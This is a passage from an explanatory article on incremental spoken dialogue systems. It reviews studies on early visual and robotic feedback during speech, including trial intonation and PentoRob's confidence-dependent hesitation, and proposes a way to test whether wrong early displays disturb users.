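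But the recorded speaker couldn't react to a highlight. If the system had highlighted the wrong triangle, the recording would have continued, whereas a real user might have stopped, changed the description or given up. The onlookers only imagined being the speaker. Four of the videos, two for each version, were made to show the wrong action, and onlookers rated these lower. The published analysis doesn't show whether a wrong action was more annoying when it came early.

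Recordings of pairs of people playing the same game give another reason to act visibly during the turn. Speakers sometimes gave the whole position at once, as in "Put it one inch below the flag". At other times they guided their partner with short phrases, such as "down a bit", "a bit more" and "stop". An agent that waits for the end of the turn can't follow this kind of instruction, because each phrase depends on where the object is when the speaker says it. A voice agent adjusting the volume or the lights has the same problem if it waits.

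### When the speaker asks for feedback

Speakers sometimes invite a response in the middle of a sentence, so responding at that point isn't an interruption. They say a name or description with rising pitch, pause briefly, and continue once the listener shows that they understand. This is called trial intonation. In an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, one person says "A man called Annegra?", the other replies "yeah, Allegra", and the first continues the story with the corrected name.

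Buß, Baumann and Schlangen (2010), in *Collaborating on Utterances with a Spoken Dialogue System*, built a system that responds to trial intonation. The user tells it which of several puzzle pieces to pick up. If the pitch rises, the system can respond after 200 ms of silence, and if the pitch falls, it waits 500 ms, much as NUMBERS did. What it does then depends on how much it has understood:

- If the description still fits several pieces, it says "erm", which shows that it heard the user but needs more. Buß and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to choose a suitable sound.
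- If the description fits one piece, it moves the cursor there without speaking.

After moving the cursor, the system adds a question to its own record, roughly "was that the right piece?", so that it can treat a "yeah" from the user as the answer. Without that question, the system would have to ignore the "yeah" or risk treating it as part of the next instruction.

The comparison version waited for 800 ms of silence and gave no visual feedback while the user spoke. Two of the researchers recorded 30 minutes of interactions with the two systems and discarded about 10% because of technical or recognition problems. Interactions with the incremental version were significantly shorter. Eight students watched 34 of the recordings and rated the incremental version more human-like and more responsive, but not significantly more helpful.

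This is weaker evidence than a test with ordinary users, because the two researchers knew how the system worked and presumably how to speak to it. Removing the recordings with the worst recognition problems also removed some of the cases where early feedback was most likely to be wrong. Buß and colleagues chose onlookers partly because their system was still fragile.

### A robot that moves before the instruction ends

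A movement can show how sure the system is as well as what it has guessed, while a highlight shows only the guess. *It's Not What You Do, It's How You Do It* (Hough and Schlangen, 2017) tests this with PentoRob, a robot arm the pair had introduced the year before. PentoRob picks up puzzle pieces with a magnet and puts them in numbered boxes. It can't speak, so it responds only by moving.

After each word, PentoRob estimates which piece the user means. It starts to move when the probability of the most likely piece is at least 0.05 higher than that of the second most likely. If the user says "take the green" but the recogniser outputs "grey", the arm may head for a blue piece, because the model that matches words to pieces gives a blue piece a higher probability for "grey". When the user says "uh, no, green", PentoRob rules out the piece it was heading for, chooses again and changes course.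 The user can then confirm the new choice by saying "right".

PentoRob treats "no" as a rejection of its movement only if the user could have seen where it was going, which it assumes once half the movement's expected time has passed. A voice agent could apply the same rule. If it has displayed "Rome", a "no" may be a response to the display. If it has only searched silently, the user has seen nothing to reject, so the "no" is more likely part of a self-correction.

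Hough and Schlangen compared two ways of moving. In the first version, PentoRob always moved at full speed and waited 1.5 seconds above a piece before picking it up. In the second, it moved more slowly when it was less confident, and its waiting time above the piece was

wait = 3 s × (1 − confidence)

If the two most likely pieces have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the confidence is 0.1 and the arm waits 2.7 seconds. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the arm waits less than half a second. The user therefore gets the most time to object when the robot is most likely to be wrong.

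Twelve people watched videos of another person giving the robot instructions and rated its understanding and confidence after each piece. The researchers excluded one viewer who hadn't followed the instructions. The viewers' ratings of the robot's confidence correlated much more strongly with its internal confidence in the second version (0.73) than in the first (0.40). Ratings of understanding correlated well with the internal measure in both versions (0.92 and 0.84).

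The difference in confidence ratings was statistically significant, but the analysis treated the 88 ratings per version as independent, although they came from 11 people watching the same eight clips. Because participants watched videos instead of working with the robot, the study also doesn't show whether the hesitation would have led them to correct it sooner.

### Does early feedback disturb the speaker?

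Early feedback can do harm in at least two ways. The speaker may break off to correct a wrong guess that the rest of the sentence would have settled anyway. The speaker may also leave a wrong guess uncorrected because they didn't notice it, assumed the system was right, or decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

There is little evidence on the first. Skantze and Hjalmarsson found no significant difference between their two versions in how long players spoke or how quickly they answered. But with only ten players, they could have missed a moderate effect, and their system didn't respond during the player's turn. In the map game, the odds that a speaker would steer with short phrases rather than give a position all at once rose by about 11% with each trial. This suggests that watching a partner act may change how people speak, though not necessarily for the worse. But those speakers were instructing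 another person, not a machine that had guessed wrong.

The evidence for the second is only indirect. The players who felt that the fastest version of Eve understood them better, though it was only quicker, might also have checked its guesses less carefully. Krahmer and colleagues' study of spoken confirmations can't show how often people leave a mistake uncorrected, because it excluded users who accepted a wrong value.

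None of these studies measured how often people stop speaking because of a wrong early display, or how often they leave one uncorrected. Until someone does, an agent shouldn't treat silence about a displayed city as agreement, and it still needs a clear "yes" before booking. Highlighting a guess is safer than saying it aloud, since the user can ignore a highlight and keep talking.

A developer could measure both effects in a prototype that can't book anything. In some requests, chosen at random, the agent would deliberately display a wrong city while the user was still speaking. In others, it would display the same wrong city only after the endpoint. The developer would record how often users broke off, how long each request took and how often the wrong city remained at the end.
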